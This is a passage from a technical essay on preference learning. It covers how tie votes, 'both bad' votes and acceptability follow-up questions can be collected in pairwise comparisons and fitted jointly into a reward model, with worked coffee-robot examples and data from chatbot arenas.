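The row for a gap of 1 matches the hundred answers at the start. Two shares, 50% for A and 12% for B, are enough to work out both the gap and δ. Discarding, guessing and half-and-half labels get the gap wrong because they leave out δ. Liu and colleagues show that random guessing can reduce the estimated gap by at most log((1 + k²) / 2k), which is 0.43 for k = e and 0.96 for k = 5. That error is serious when most gaps are small, and they cite ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF whose average gap was between −0.6 and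 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs.

The tie model still has the missing constant of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If both returns are −3, the probability that A wins is

e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e·e⁻³) = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 27%

If both are +3, every e⁻³ becomes e³, which cancels in the same way, and the result is again 27%. Two broken cups and two perfect deliveries therefore have the same 46% chance of a tie, so the algorithm can't learn from a tie how good the clips are. More ties can narrow the estimated gap between two clips or raise the estimate of k, but they can't move both clips up or down the scale together.

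A tie model does not distinguish a pair of acceptable responses from a pair of unacceptable ones. Two of Liu and colleagues' examples illustrate this. Both are pairs of chatbot responses to which the ten reward models gave an average gap of almost zero. In one, a user wants help with a running routine, and each response asks a sensible question about what kind of running or programme the user has in mind. In the other, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, and the responses are a list that breaks off in mid-sentence and a rambling paragraph about homelessness and poverty. Most people would probably accept both responses about running and neither of those about Dickens. The near-zero averages may not reflect human ties, though, because the ten models' gaps varied by far more than the average gap.

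The model can also give wrong results when people decline to choose because both options are bad. Suppose the robot breaks the cup in both clips and also ruins a laptop in B. Someone who rejects both may still be sure that B is worse. An algorithm that records her reply as a tie will pull R(A) and R(B) together, which gets the comparison wrong, and it still won't learn that she found both clips unacceptable. Berens and Funke observed such refusals when they let people take neither option.

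### Do modelled ties improve the result?

In the first of two tests of the tie model, Liu and colleagues made up a reward function, generated answers from the Rao–Kupper formula, and trained one network with the ties and another with each tie replaced by a random winner. Modelling the ties reduced the average error in the gaps by 0.021 for k = 2, 0.024 for k = 5 and 0.035 for k = 10. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but answers generated by the formula can't show whether people follow it.

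The second test required comparisons of real responses with ties marked. The researchers had no such data from people, so they asked two language models whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama3-70b found 847 ties (about 0.5% of the collection) and Qwen2-72b found 3,553 (about 2%). This fourfold difference suggests that "equally good" has no settled meaning.

With so few ties, training on the whole collection would hardly have changed anything, so the group kept the ties and varied the number of other pairs. They fine-tuned one language model with the tie formula and another with ordinary direct preference optimization. Each of the two labelling models then judged the results of training on the other's labels. The tie version won more often as the share of ties grew. With Llama's labels and Qwen as judge, it won more than half the time whenever ties made up over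 20% of the data. With Qwen's labels and Llama as judge, it did slightly worse.

The method won clearly when the data contained only ties, but this probably isn't its best result. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward network. A response's reward depends on how much more likely the fine-tuned model is to write it than the starting model was. Before training, the two models are the same, so every response has a reward of zero and every pair is already tied. The slope of the tie loss is zero at that point, so training on ties alone should leave the model unchanged. If so, the judges compared an unchanged model with one trained on arbitrary winners of close pairs. The win would then be evidence that forcing choices between near-equal responses does damage, not that the ties taught the model to write better responses.

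The choice of k is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues set it to 5 because that value had given the best accuracy in their earlier correction experiment. At k = 5, the formula predicts ties for 67% of equal pairs and 19% of pairs with a gap of 3, far more than either labelling model produced. The selected training data did contain a larger share of ties, but the experimenters chose that share, so it is weak evidence of how a person uses the button. Estimating k from human answers would be a fairer test, and Liu and colleagues name the lack of human-labelled ties as their main limitation.

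Their judges were asked which of two responses was more helpful and could answer "A", "B", "Neither" or "Both". The win rates include only the "A" and "B" answers. "Both" and "Neither" might have separated pairs of useful responses from pairs of useless ones, although a judge could also have used either word for a tie.

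## Asking whether both behaviours are acceptable

When a person can't rank two clips of the coffee robot, the algorithm can use her answer to the acceptability follow-up to estimate where the clips lie on the scale. It couldn't learn this from any comparison between the two.

A search of the literature found no study that asks people whether both trajectories are acceptable after they fail to rank them, but the search didn't cover every possible wording, so one may exist. The nearest work found was a simulation. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who judges decisions by several priorities, such as saving as many lives as possible and protecting her family. She is in conflict when strong priorities favour different options, for example when she can save either her mother or a thousand strangers from a runaway trolley. She is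 indifferent when no priority favours either option, as with a choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag.

When the simulated people could report that they were undecided, the algorithm needed considerably fewer queries to learn their priorities. The option helped even when a single reply stood for both conflict and indifference. This supports collecting undecided answers, but neither conflict nor indifference shows how good the options are.

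### The procedure and the possible replies

The procedure has four steps:

1. The program shows clips A and B and asks which is better. The person can answer "A", "B" or "I can't say".
2. If she names a winner, the program records a comparative label and moves on to the next pair.
3. If she can't say, the program keeps both clips on the screen and asks whether they are acceptable for a stated purpose, such as bringing coffee to a colleague's desk.
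4. The program records her reply as in the table below. The *acceptability threshold*, c, is the return above which she tends to call a delivery acceptable.

| Reply | What the algorithm can record |
|---|---|
| Both are acceptable | R(A) and R(B) are probably above c |
| Both are unacceptable | R(A) and R(B) are probably below c |
| Only A is acceptable | R(A) is probably above c and R(B) below it, so A ranks above B |
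| Only B is acceptable | R(B) is probably above c and R(A) below it, so B ranks above A |
| I can't tell | Nothing |

Two acceptable clips aren't necessarily equal, so the algorithm can record both labels without also recording a tie.

Someone who can't rank two clips may still accept only one of them. On a single scale, this can happen if the cutoff c lies between two almost equally good clips, but it should be rare. Suppose returns are spread evenly over ten points, c is in the middle, and she can't rank clips less than one point apart. The clips in an undecided pair are then about half a point apart on average, so c falls between them in about one pair in twenty.

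If a person accepts only one clip in a third of the pairs she cannot choose between, she is probably using different standards for the two questions. For example, she may find a quick delivery with a small spill just as good as a slow, clean one, but know that the office forbids spills. The program could then ask her to compare the clips again before it records a ranking. If it offered only "both acceptable" and "both unacceptable", she would have to mislabel one clip or give no answer, and the program would not detect the conflict.

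### What the labels add across pairs

Suppose a person compares twenty pairs of delivery clips, with no clip in more than one pair, and can't rank the clips in any pair. Her answers show at most that the two clips in each pair are close. Because nothing links the pairs, the algorithm could raise or lower both scores in any pair together without contradicting her. Scoring every clip by the same features, such as time and spills, limits these shifts somewhat but still doesn't show which deliveries are good enough.

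She then judges both clips acceptable in ten pairs and both unacceptable in the other ten, which gives 40 absolute labels. If she kept to one standard, each of the 20 acceptable clips ranks above each of the 20 unacceptable ones, giving 20 × 20 = 400 orderings between clips she never saw together. The other 380 possible pairs, in which both clips have the same label, remain unranked.

The 400 orderings all come from twenty replies with two possible outcomes each, so they are not independent and together carry at most 20 bits of information. Sorting 40 clips completely takes at least 159 bits. A careless reply also creates more unfounded orderings than a careless comparison, which creates only one. Calling two clips of broken cups "both acceptable" puts both above all 20 unacceptable clips and so creates 40.

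An algorithm trained on the 400 orderings as if they were ordinary comparisons would be far too confident. Every acceptable clip would beat every unacceptable one, so the Bradley–Terry loss would keep falling as the two groups' scores moved apart. Fitting the 40 labels directly is safer, while accounting for the fact that each reply produced two of them.

The number of orderings also depends on how the replies split between acceptable and unacceptable. With eighteen acceptable pairs and two unacceptable ones, it drops to 36 × 4 = 144. If she accepts every pair, there are no orderings, although the 40 labels still show that the clips are good enough. The follow-up therefore yields the fewest orderings when the robot almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

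The follow-up question also leaves out every pair in which she names a winner. If the robot breaks the cup in both clips but spills coffee on the laptop only in B, she answers "A" and the program does not record that both deliveries were unacceptable. The labels come only from clips that were hard to rank, and the share of acceptable clips may be quite different among the rest.

### Ballots with four buttons

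A program can also offer the acceptability replies alongside the comparison. On LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, a user can vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a dataset of 140,000 conversations that records these as four separate outcomes.

In *FlagEval-Arena*, Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) published vote shares for an earlier sample that LMArena shared in 2023 and for their own site, which is aimed at Chinese users. Their ballot has six buttons because users can say whether the winner is better or much better. The table combines these two strengths of preference.

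| Vote | LMArena sample | FlagEval-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 31.6% | 41.0% |
| B is better | 32.5% | 44.1% |
| Tie | 18.8% | 8.6% |
| Both are bad | 17.2% | 6.3% |

In about 36% of the LMArena votes, voters chose no winner, and in almost half of those they marked both answers as bad. This is good indirect evidence that an acceptability follow-up would be informative, since asking would mostly waste time if nearly all undecided pairs were acceptable. The other undecided votes are harder to interpret, because a "tie" could mean two excellent answers or two mediocre ones.

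On FlagEval-Arena, people named no winner in only 15% of votes. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the extra buttons, which let people record a slight preference. But the two sites also had different users, languages and chatbots, so the buttons may explain only part of it. Zheng and colleagues welcome having fewer such votes because ties add little to a ranking. But this could make it harder to learn an acceptability threshold. If people who would have pressed "both are bad" press "A is better" instead, their votes don't record that they disliked both answers.

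In Scale AI's chatbot ranking, SEAL Showdown, users choose between "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad", according to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). This separates good ties from bad ones more clearly than LMArena's ballot, but a user who finds both answers mediocre has no neutral button. Users can skip a comparison only before they see the answers, so they can't skip to indicate that the answers were hard to judge.

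Even when voters can choose between "both good" and "both bad", the ranking may not use the distinction. Scale AI converts each vote to 1, 0.5 or 0, with 0.5 for a tie, so both kinds of tie apparently affect the ranking in the same way. A user in a Hugging Face discussion thread, *Human level representation?*, quotes rating code that also gives 0.5 to both. With this coding, the average score over all votes is always 0.5, however bad the answers are.

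Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* recodes LMArena's data so that a tie still counts as 0.5 but "both bad" counts as 0 for each chatbot. With the LMArena vote shares in the table, the average score would be 0.41, and it would fall further if people chose "both bad" more often. The recoding keeps some information about how good the answers were, but an excellent answer that loses to a slightly better one also gets 0.

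The user in the Hugging Face thread suggests counting "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence over both chatbots. Human intelligence would then be an imaginary competitor in the ranking, and a chatbot's rating relative to it would indicate how often people find that chatbot's answers good enough. Economists call this kind of extra choice an *outside option*.

With a four-button ballot, a person answers in one click but may have to choose between two true statements. Suppose the robot breaks the cup in both clips of all 100 pairs, and the person can still rank the clips in 80 of them. She could press "both bad" every time, which would give 200 absolute labels and no rankings. She could also pick a winner in those 80 pairs and press "both bad" for the other 20. The algorithm has no record of which rule she follows, so it can't use an answer of "A" to determine whether A was good enough.

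Suppose a person compares 100 pairs of clips and cannot choose in 20 of them. With the acceptability follow-up, she ranks 80 pairs and labels each of the 40 clips in the other 20 as acceptable or unacceptable. "Both unacceptable" has a clearer meaning when she has already tried to rank the clips. The follow-up would add about 36 questions to every 100 comparisons at LMArena's rate of undecided votes, and 15 at FlagEval-Arena's.

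### What draws reveal about quality

Chatbot rankings usually treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally capable, and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three collections of votes. The LMArena collection has 106,000 votes on 55 text-only models, SearchArena has 24,000 on 13 models that look up information, and VisionArena has 30,000 on 17 models that can interpret images. Draws make up 30–40% of each collection.

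The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They compared updating after every vote with updating only after wins and losses. Both versions still had to predict draws, which they did when the two models had similar chances of winning.

Ignoring draws when updating ratings improved the predictions, with average relative gains ranging from 0.5% for the TrueSkill rating system to 3.0% for Elo. On SearchArena, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using less data.

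Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 score the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 LMArena queries from 0 to 5. The risk ratio for a draw was 1.37 for queries scored 0 for difficulty (very easy) and 1.35 for those scored 0 for subjectivity (highly objective). If 35% of other votes were draws, a ratio of 1.37 would mean that 48% of votes on very easy queries were draws. The gap between the models' ratings mattered much less. Even for the 10% of votes with the largest gaps, the risk ratio was between 0.89 and 0.96.

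The group explains draws by saying that both models tend to succeed on easy queries and to reach the same answer on objective ones. If so, many draws are evidence that both answers were good. However, the study gives every draw the same label, and its draw rate of 30–40% suggests that this label covers both ties and "both bad" votes, which together made up 36% of the earlier LMArena sample. In that case, draws on very easy queries could be mostly ties between good answers, and draws on hard queries could be mostly "both bad" votes.

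That would also explain why harder queries didn't have significantly fewer draws than average, since "both bad" votes may replace ties between good answers as difficulty rises. The data fit equally well with the simpler explanation that difficulty matters only for the easiest queries. Anyone could test this with LMArena's 2025 dataset, which records the two outcomes separately. Until then, a draw is weak evidence that both answers were good if the query was very easy, and very little evidence about quality otherwise.

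The improvement in predictions isn't a reason to drop ties when training a reward function. Two chatbots of very different ability can both name the capital of France. Their answers should get the same reward, even though it would be a mistake to move the chatbots' overall ratings closer together.

### Asking about the winner as well

Market researchers have a similar problem. If a survey offers three coffee machines and "none of these", someone who picks "none" doesn't reveal which machine she likes best. In a *dual-response design*, she first has to pick the best machine and then says whether she would buy it.

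For the coffee robot, the questions could be "Which delivery is better?" and "Would you let the robot do that in your office?" Suppose she picks A. If she then says no, both clips are unacceptable, because she ranked B no higher than A. If she says yes, only A gets a label, since B could be acceptable or unacceptable.

A dual-response design includes the acceptability question for every pair, so it would detect the broken cups that the acceptability follow-up misses. In the example of 100 pairs of broken cups, it would produce 200 labels as well as the 80 rankings. But it would take 200 questions instead of 120, and the forced choices on the other 20 pairs might be guesses.

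One compromise is to let her answer "I can't say" and to ask her about acceptability after every undecided pair and a random tenth of the decided pairs. In the same example, this would take about 128 questions. Her answers would show whether the clips in decided pairs are acceptable as often as those in undecided pairs, which we couldn't learn by asking only after undecided pairs.

The purchase question also has the advantage of a clear alternative, since a person who doesn't buy the coffee machine keeps her money. When she is asked "Is this delivery acceptable?", she doesn't know whether the robot would try again, call for help or leave her without coffee if she said no.

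### Acceptable for what purpose?

A few spilled drops may be acceptable while the robot practises in a laboratory but not when it serves guests. If a person imagines the laboratory for one pair and the guests for the next, she applies two different thresholds, and her labels are no longer enough to rank the behaviours in one pair against those in the other. The question should therefore state what the delivery is for and what happens if she rejects it.

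Even when the purpose is clear, a single label may cover too many criteria. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that people find it hard to name the better of two robot trajectories because the answer often depends on the criterion. Its method asks them to compare the trajectories separately on criteria such as speed, safety and smoothness, and lets them name criteria themselves. Judging acceptability is difficult for the same reason, since a delivery can be safe enough but too slow.

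Short clips can also make acceptability difficult to judge. If one clip shows the robot lifting the cup and the other shows it arriving at the desk, neither shows a whole delivery to accept or reject. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* uses full trajectories partly because clips from different stages of a task are hard to compare.

Some standards apply only across several deliveries. Flanigan and Si call a priority *inseparable* when judging one case by it depends on what happens in others. For example, a person might accept one delivery in which the robot serves Anna before Ben, but object if the robot serves Anna first every day. Labels for individual clips can't express this objection, however carefully the program words the question.

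### Standards that change during a session

The 400 implied orderings depend on the person using the same threshold throughout. *FARPLS* (2024), which presents a system to help people compare robot trajectories, describes a participant who changed his mind partway through judging a robot that had to pick up a can and move it to another table. At first he thought the robot must never knock the can over, because it probably couldn't pick it up afterwards. Then he saw a robot push the can down and grab it anyway, and he changed the priority he gave to collisions. If the program had asked him about acceptability, he might have labelled the same clip differently before and after that moment.

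A gradual change would be harder to notice. Suppose a person watches a clumsy robot in the morning and accepts a delivery with a return of 4. In the afternoon she watches a better robot and rejects a delivery with a return of 6. The labels then imply that the first delivery was better. If she always accepts the better half of what she has recently seen, she will keep accepting half of the clips however much the robot improves.

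Repeating a few early pairs near the end of the session can reveal a change in her standard as well as fatigue. If she now rejects clips that she accepted before, the algorithm should use a separate threshold for each part of the session, or compare labels only within the same part. Showing her a fixed set of reference clips at intervals might keep her standard steady, although the choice of clips would influence what she considers acceptable.

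### An easy way out

A person may give an undecided answer to avoid effort. Several participants in *FARPLS* felt bored and mentally exhausted after comparing similar trajectories of the same simple task, and many kept asking how many pairs were left. Someone in this state could answer "I can't say" and then "both acceptable" without looking closely. The algorithm would record two absolute labels, which could do more harm than one random comparison.

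The follow-up question could also discourage people from answering "I can't say". Naming a winner takes one click, while "I can't say" leads to a second question, so a tired person may soon learn to pick a clip at random because it is faster. The share of undecided answers would then fall during the session, and she would seem to have become more decisive. A four-button ballot avoids this incentive because every reply takes one click.

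Asking about acceptability after some decided pairs, as in the compromise above, would weaken the incentive to name a winner just to avoid the follow-up question. The program could also include a few pairs with obvious answers, such as two broken cups, to detect people who accept everything.

### The wording of the question

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) took kidney decisions that McElfresh and colleagues had given to people and replaced the coin flip with replies that give a reason for indecision: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

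The experiment tested these wordings only on language models, so it doesn't show whether people would distinguish two deserving patients from two undeserving ones, or how often people would choose each reply. The models rarely chose any of the undecided replies, although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

These results suggest that language models would be poor substitutes for people in trials of the follow-up question, although testing it on models first would be cheaper. Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned several models on 3,960 human decisions that included coin flips. The models began to give undecided replies, but more than 60% of these were in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

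In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants how a delivery game awards points and then asked them to compare paths through it. Nine people saw the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", nine saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and nine saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes moved people's answers slightly but significantly towards the path with the higher summed reward. Asking about decision-making was meant to make people judge by regret instead. It had no significant effect, perhaps because people's answers were already close to the regret model. Each wording had nine people, and the significance tests compare individual answers rather than people, so one or two unusual participants could have influenced the result.

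In another version of the game, tunnels moved the vehicle to random places. Ten people answered the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was supposed to make them consider where the vehicle would end up. Instead, their answers moved significantly towards the regret model. A question's wording can change answers in a way its designers didn't intend, so a pilot study should measure its effect.

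An acceptability question could be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the robot drives carefully, but somebody bumps into it and the coffee spills. The outcome is unacceptable, but the robot's decisions may be fine. If the robot races past a child and spills nothing, the outcome is acceptable but its decisions are not. In each case, "Was the result acceptable?" and "Did the robot act acceptably?" would get different labels, and an algorithm that mixed the labels would learn a threshold that matched neither question.

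Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained one group of ten people to add up each path's rewards and another ten to calculate its regret, while a control group of ten learned neither. In the delivery game, both kinds of training brought answers significantly closer to the model being taught. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new participants, who trained on the delivery game but compared paths in a spaceship game. Training in summed reward still affected their answers, but training in regret did not.

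The researchers suspect that learning the regret calculation and then a new game tired people out. Participants in that group reported finding it harder to focus and follow the method. For an acceptability question, this suggests teaching a simple rule, such as "reject any delivery that someone would have to clean up after", rather than a calculation.

Training may be less appropriate for acceptability than for comparisons, though. In the delivery game, everyone learned the same rewards, and the training changed only how they used those rewards to compare paths. Teaching people which deliveries to accept would change the threshold the question is meant to measure. Such training is reasonable if a company wants labellers to apply its rules, but not if it wants to find out what people would accept.

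Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded all "can't tell" answers from their analysis, so their experiments don't show whether a differently worded question would have left fewer people undecided.

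## Fitting one reward to comparisons and acceptability labels

After a session with follow-up questions, a program might have 80 comparisons between the coffee robot's clips and 40 acceptability labels. It could train a reward network on the comparisons and a separate classifier on the labels, but the classifier might then accept one clip and reject another that the reward network scores higher. Fitting a single reward function to both kinds of answer prevents this inconsistency and lets each kind correct estimates based on the other.

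### One formula for both kinds of answer

The joint model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons and adds a formula for the labels:

P(a person calls τ acceptable) = σ(α(R(τ) − c))

A clip whose return equals the acceptability threshold c has a 50% chance of being labelled "acceptable". The slope α sets how fast this chance changes near the threshold. For a clip 1 point above c, the chance is 57% with α = 0.3, 73% with α = 1 and 95% with α = 3.

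With α = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with c in place of the second clip's return. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) likewise interpret ratings as comparisons with an imaginary item whose score is the threshold.

As with comparisons alone, the algorithm maximises the summed log-probability of the recorded answers:

log-likelihood = Σ log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)), over all comparisons
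 + w · Σ log σ(α(R(τ) − c)), over the acceptable clips
 + w · Σ log σ(α(c − R(τ))), over the unacceptable clips

An undecided pair can add a tie term to the first line, such as the half-and-half loss with its sign reversed.

The weight w sets how much each label counts relative to a comparison. With w = 0 the algorithm ignores the labels, and with w = 1 every answer counts once. Unlike α, the weight doesn't change the model's formula for the chance that a person accepts a given clip. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to combine comparisons and scores from language models acting as judges, multiplying the comparison terms by ω and the score terms by 1 − ω, with ω = 0.5. Like w = 1, this treats the two kinds of answer equally, but it also halves the weight of all the answers relative to any prior assumptions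 about the rewards.

Fageot and colleagues prove that their version has exactly one best fit if the scores and the threshold have normal prior distributions. The proof applies when each item has its own score or when scores are weighted sums of an item's features, but not when a neural network computes the scores.

### The threshold as a zero point

If the algorithm adds 100 to every return and to c, every R(A) − R(B) and every R(τ) − c stays the same, so the comparisons and acceptability labels determine only R − c. The algorithm can therefore fix c at 0 and fit only the returns. A positive return then means that a person would more likely than not accept the clip.

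Acceptability labels supply the missing constant in the earlier example of two safe deliveries and two broken cups. Both pairs can still have a gap of 1, but the deliveries might now have returns of 3 and 2, and the breakages −3 and −4. A robot planning sixteen routes could stop and ask for help if the best route scored below zero. To be more cautious, it could require a 90% chance of acceptance, which means a return of at least log 9 ≈ 2.2 when α = 1.

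The comparisons also help determine α, because they fix the size of the gaps between returns. Without them, the algorithm could double every return's distance from the threshold and halve α without changing any prediction. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses separate precision parameters for comparisons and ratings, so it fixes the scale by setting the spread of the items' values.

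A real item can also set the scale's zero point. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) asks people how much worse an image looks than the undistorted original, and adds the original to the model as an extra competitor. For the coffee robot, the reference could be a clip that people find barely acceptable.

The zero point applies to the return of the whole trajectory. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per second and 5 per spill, and a person accepts deliveries with returns above −15. A ten-second delivery with no spills has a return of −10, which is 5 points above the threshold. If the algorithm spread the 15 points over the seconds of the delivery, it could teach the robot to delay, as in the earlier example where the robot did best by never arriving. The algorithm should add the 15 points once per trajectory, or keep c as a separate number and use it only to decide whether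 a route is good enough.

### Four clips and no link between the pairs

Suppose a person can't choose between clips A and B, or between C and D, and never compares a clip from one pair with a clip from the other. The algorithm uses the half-and-half loss for ties and sets α = 1, w = 1 and c = 0. It also gives each reward a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which adds a penalty of R²/2 to the loss for each clip.

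Before the follow-up, the ties favour equal rewards within each pair and the prior favours rewards of zero. All four rewards are therefore 0, and the predicted chance that A beats C is 50%.

She then calls A and B acceptable, and C and D unacceptable. A and B have the same data, so they get the same reward, r, and the tie between them has no effect on its value. For each of them, the algorithm minimises

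r²/2 − log σ(r)

The slope of this expression is r − σ(−r), which is zero at r ≈ 0.40, since σ(−0.40) ≈ 0.40. By the same argument, C and D get about −0.40. The gap between A and C is then 0.80, so the predicted chance that A beats C rises to σ(0.80) ≈ 69%.

How far the rewards move depends on the settings:

| Change to the example | Rewards of A and B | Rewards of C and D | Chance that A beats C |
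|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.40 | −0.40 | 69% |
| Steeper slope, α = 2 | +0.52 | −0.52 | 74% |
| Half weight for labels, w = 0.5 | +0.22 | −0.22 | 61% |
| Prior standard deviation of 2 | +1.04 | −1.04 | 89% |
| She accepts all four clips | +0.40 | +0.40 | 50% |

With only four labels, the prior has a large influence. Her answers determine the direction of the change, but the 69% figure comes largely from assuming that rewards are rarely far from the threshold. In the last row, the labels raise all four rewards without ranking any clip above another.

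Labels can also change the estimated rewards of clips that nobody has labelled. If she had called A acceptable and said nothing about the others, the most probable rewards would be about +0.35 for A and +0.07 for B, because the tie raises the estimate for B. Goldberger and Rudi describe the same effect with comparisons. If people prefer A to B, a good rating for B also raises the estimate for A.

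A simpler procedure would first fit the rewards to the comparisons and then find the α and c that best match the labels. It would fail in this example because all four rewards would stay at 0, so no threshold could separate A from C. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a related test with language models, in which people had graded how strongly they preferred one response to another. Learning the cutoffs between grades together with the reward predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of 448 test pairs. When the cutoffs were fitted after the reward model was trained, the best result was 16.1%. Those cutoffs apply to differences between rewards and can't supply a zero point, so the test is only indirect evidence for fitting an acceptability threshold jointly with the reward.

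### What a two-button follow-up measures

The calculation above treats "both acceptable" as two separate labels. This suits a follow-up that also offers the replies "only A" and "only B", because she could then have given the clips different labels. For two clips exactly at the threshold, independent labels would differ half the time.

With only two buttons, the model has to leave out the cases in which the labels differ. If people in those cases don't answer, and p(A) and p(B) are the chances that each clip is acceptable, then

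P(both acceptable) = p(A)p(B) / [p(A)p(B) + (1 − p(A))(1 − p(B))] = σ(α(R(A) + R(B) − 2c))

Each reply now contributes one term to the log-likelihood. In the four-clip example, the rewards become +0.34 and −0.34, and the chance that A beats C falls from 69% to 66%.

In this formula, a comparison depends on the difference between two returns, and the two-button follow-up adds information about their sum. If A's return is 1 higher than B's and the two sum to 3, then A's return is 2 and B's is 1. However, the sum doesn't show how much each clip contributed, so a very good clip could hide a mediocre one if no comparison separates them.

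### More than two grades

People can often make finer distinctions than acceptable and unacceptable. They might call a delivery "unacceptable", "acceptable" or "good". The model then needs two thresholds, b₁ and b₂, and the chance of the middle grade is

P(acceptable) = σ(α(b₂ − R)) − σ(α(b₁ − R))

The chance of "unacceptable" is σ(α(b₁ − R)), the chance of "good" is σ(α(R − b₂)), and "acceptable" has the remaining probability. With α = 1, b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 1, a clip with a return of 0.5 has an 18% chance of "unacceptable", 44% of "acceptable" and 38% of "good". The algorithm can still set one threshold to zero, but it has to estimate the distance from it to the other.

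*ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) combines such grades with comparisons to learn which walking patterns suit the wearer of an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the legs. The wearer grades each pattern and may compare it with the previous one. The lowest grade marks patterns that feel unsafe or uncomfortable, so b₁ serves as an acceptability threshold.

Their formula for grades follows Chu and Ghahramani's ordinal regression with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a prior under which similar behaviours tend to have similar rewards. In the four-clip example, each reward had its own independent prior, so a label on one clip could affect another clip's estimated reward only through a tie. With a Gaussian process, calling one walking pattern uncomfortable also lowers the estimated rewards of patterns with nearly the same step length and speed.

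Three grades can carry up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit for two, but they reach that maximum only if people use all three about equally often. Comparisons still help rank clips that share a grade. Li and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance because estimating them during learning can take a lot of computation. A wrong guess about the threshold b₁ would misplace the boundary of the uncomfortable region even if the algorithm ranked every pattern correctly.

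### A threshold for each purpose

If people rank deliveries the same way in the laboratory as in front of guests, but are stricter with guests, the algorithm can use one reward function with two thresholds, c(laboratory) and c(guests). It can then learn the reward from the comparisons in both settings, and only the thresholds need labels from their own setting. If speed matters more in the laboratory than with guests, the rankings differ too, and a second threshold isn't enough.

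With language models, every prompt can have its own threshold. Rho and Lee, whose simulated labeller could reject both responses, assume that the value of this outside option varies with the prompt, since people may tolerate small errors in a story that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer. The reward network learns only how far a response is above or below its prompt's threshold:

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

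Fitting one reward to both comparisons and acceptability labels gives scores on different prompts a common zero. A response that scores −1 is probably unacceptable whatever the prompt, which comparisons alone can't establish. But a low score can mean either a weak response or a demanding prompt, because both reduce the same number. If a prompt has no labels, where its scores fall relative to zero depends entirely on what the network has learned from similar prompts.

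The rating formula may also need to vary between data sources. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) puts ratings and comparisons from several studies on one quality scale. It estimates separate rating parameters for each study because some used scales from 1 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, and people's consistency depended on the procedure. Similar differences between sources of acceptability labels would be easy to overlook because the labels all use the same words.

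### Too few rejections

Suppose a person accepts every clip. If the algorithm estimates the acceptability threshold c without a prior, lowering c always makes her answers more probable, so the estimate falls without limit. If c is fixed at 0, the rewards all rise together without limit instead.

A prior stops this movement but also determines where it stops. In the four-clip example, suppose she accepts all four clips and the algorithm also estimates the threshold c. With a standard normal prior on c, the best fit is c ≈ −0.94 and rewards of about +0.24, which gives each clip a 76% chance of acceptance. With the same answers but a standard deviation of 10 for the prior on c, the threshold falls to −4.47 and the chance rises to 99%.

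If the comparisons have already fixed the rewards and α is known, one acceptable and one unacceptable clip are enough to give c a finite best value. Estimating α also requires some overlap, such as an accepted clip with a lower reward than a rejected one, to show how inconsistent the labels are. If every accepted clip has a higher reward than every rejected one, a steeper slope always fits better, and α grows without limit.

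Adding clips of broken cups would provide some rejections, but not very informative ones. Rejecting a clip with a return of −10 shows little more than that the threshold is above −10. Labels narrow down the threshold most when the clips' returns are close to it.

If labels are scarce, the algorithm can use outside knowledge. Goldberger and Rudi show that three estimates are enough to set their model's parameters: how often a comparison agrees with the true order, how often a rating is correct, and what share of items people will approve. In their main simulations, half the items are above the threshold. Raising the threshold by half a standard deviation of the items' values would cut the share of approvals from 50% to 36%. Someone who knows about a third of deliveries pass could therefore choose a sensible starting threshold.

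### People with different standards

Eva accepts deliveries only if their return is above roughly 1, while Tom accepts anything above roughly −1. With α = 1, Eva accepts 27% of clips with a return of 0, and Tom accepts 73%. Suppose Eva labels one set of these clips and Tom labels another, and each clip gets many labels. An algorithm with a single threshold can't account for Eva being stricter, so it would place Tom's clips 2 points above Eva's and predict that they win 88% of comparisons against hers, although all the clips are equally good.

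If Eva and Tom label the same clips, their differences largely cancel out. Together they accept half of the clips with a return of 0, so the average threshold is right, but their combined acceptance rate rises more slowly with return than either person's does. At a return of 2, Eva accepts 73% and Tom 95%, which averages 84%, whereas a single person with a threshold of 0 would accept 88%. Fitting one model to both people's labels would absorb this disagreement as noise and give a smaller α.

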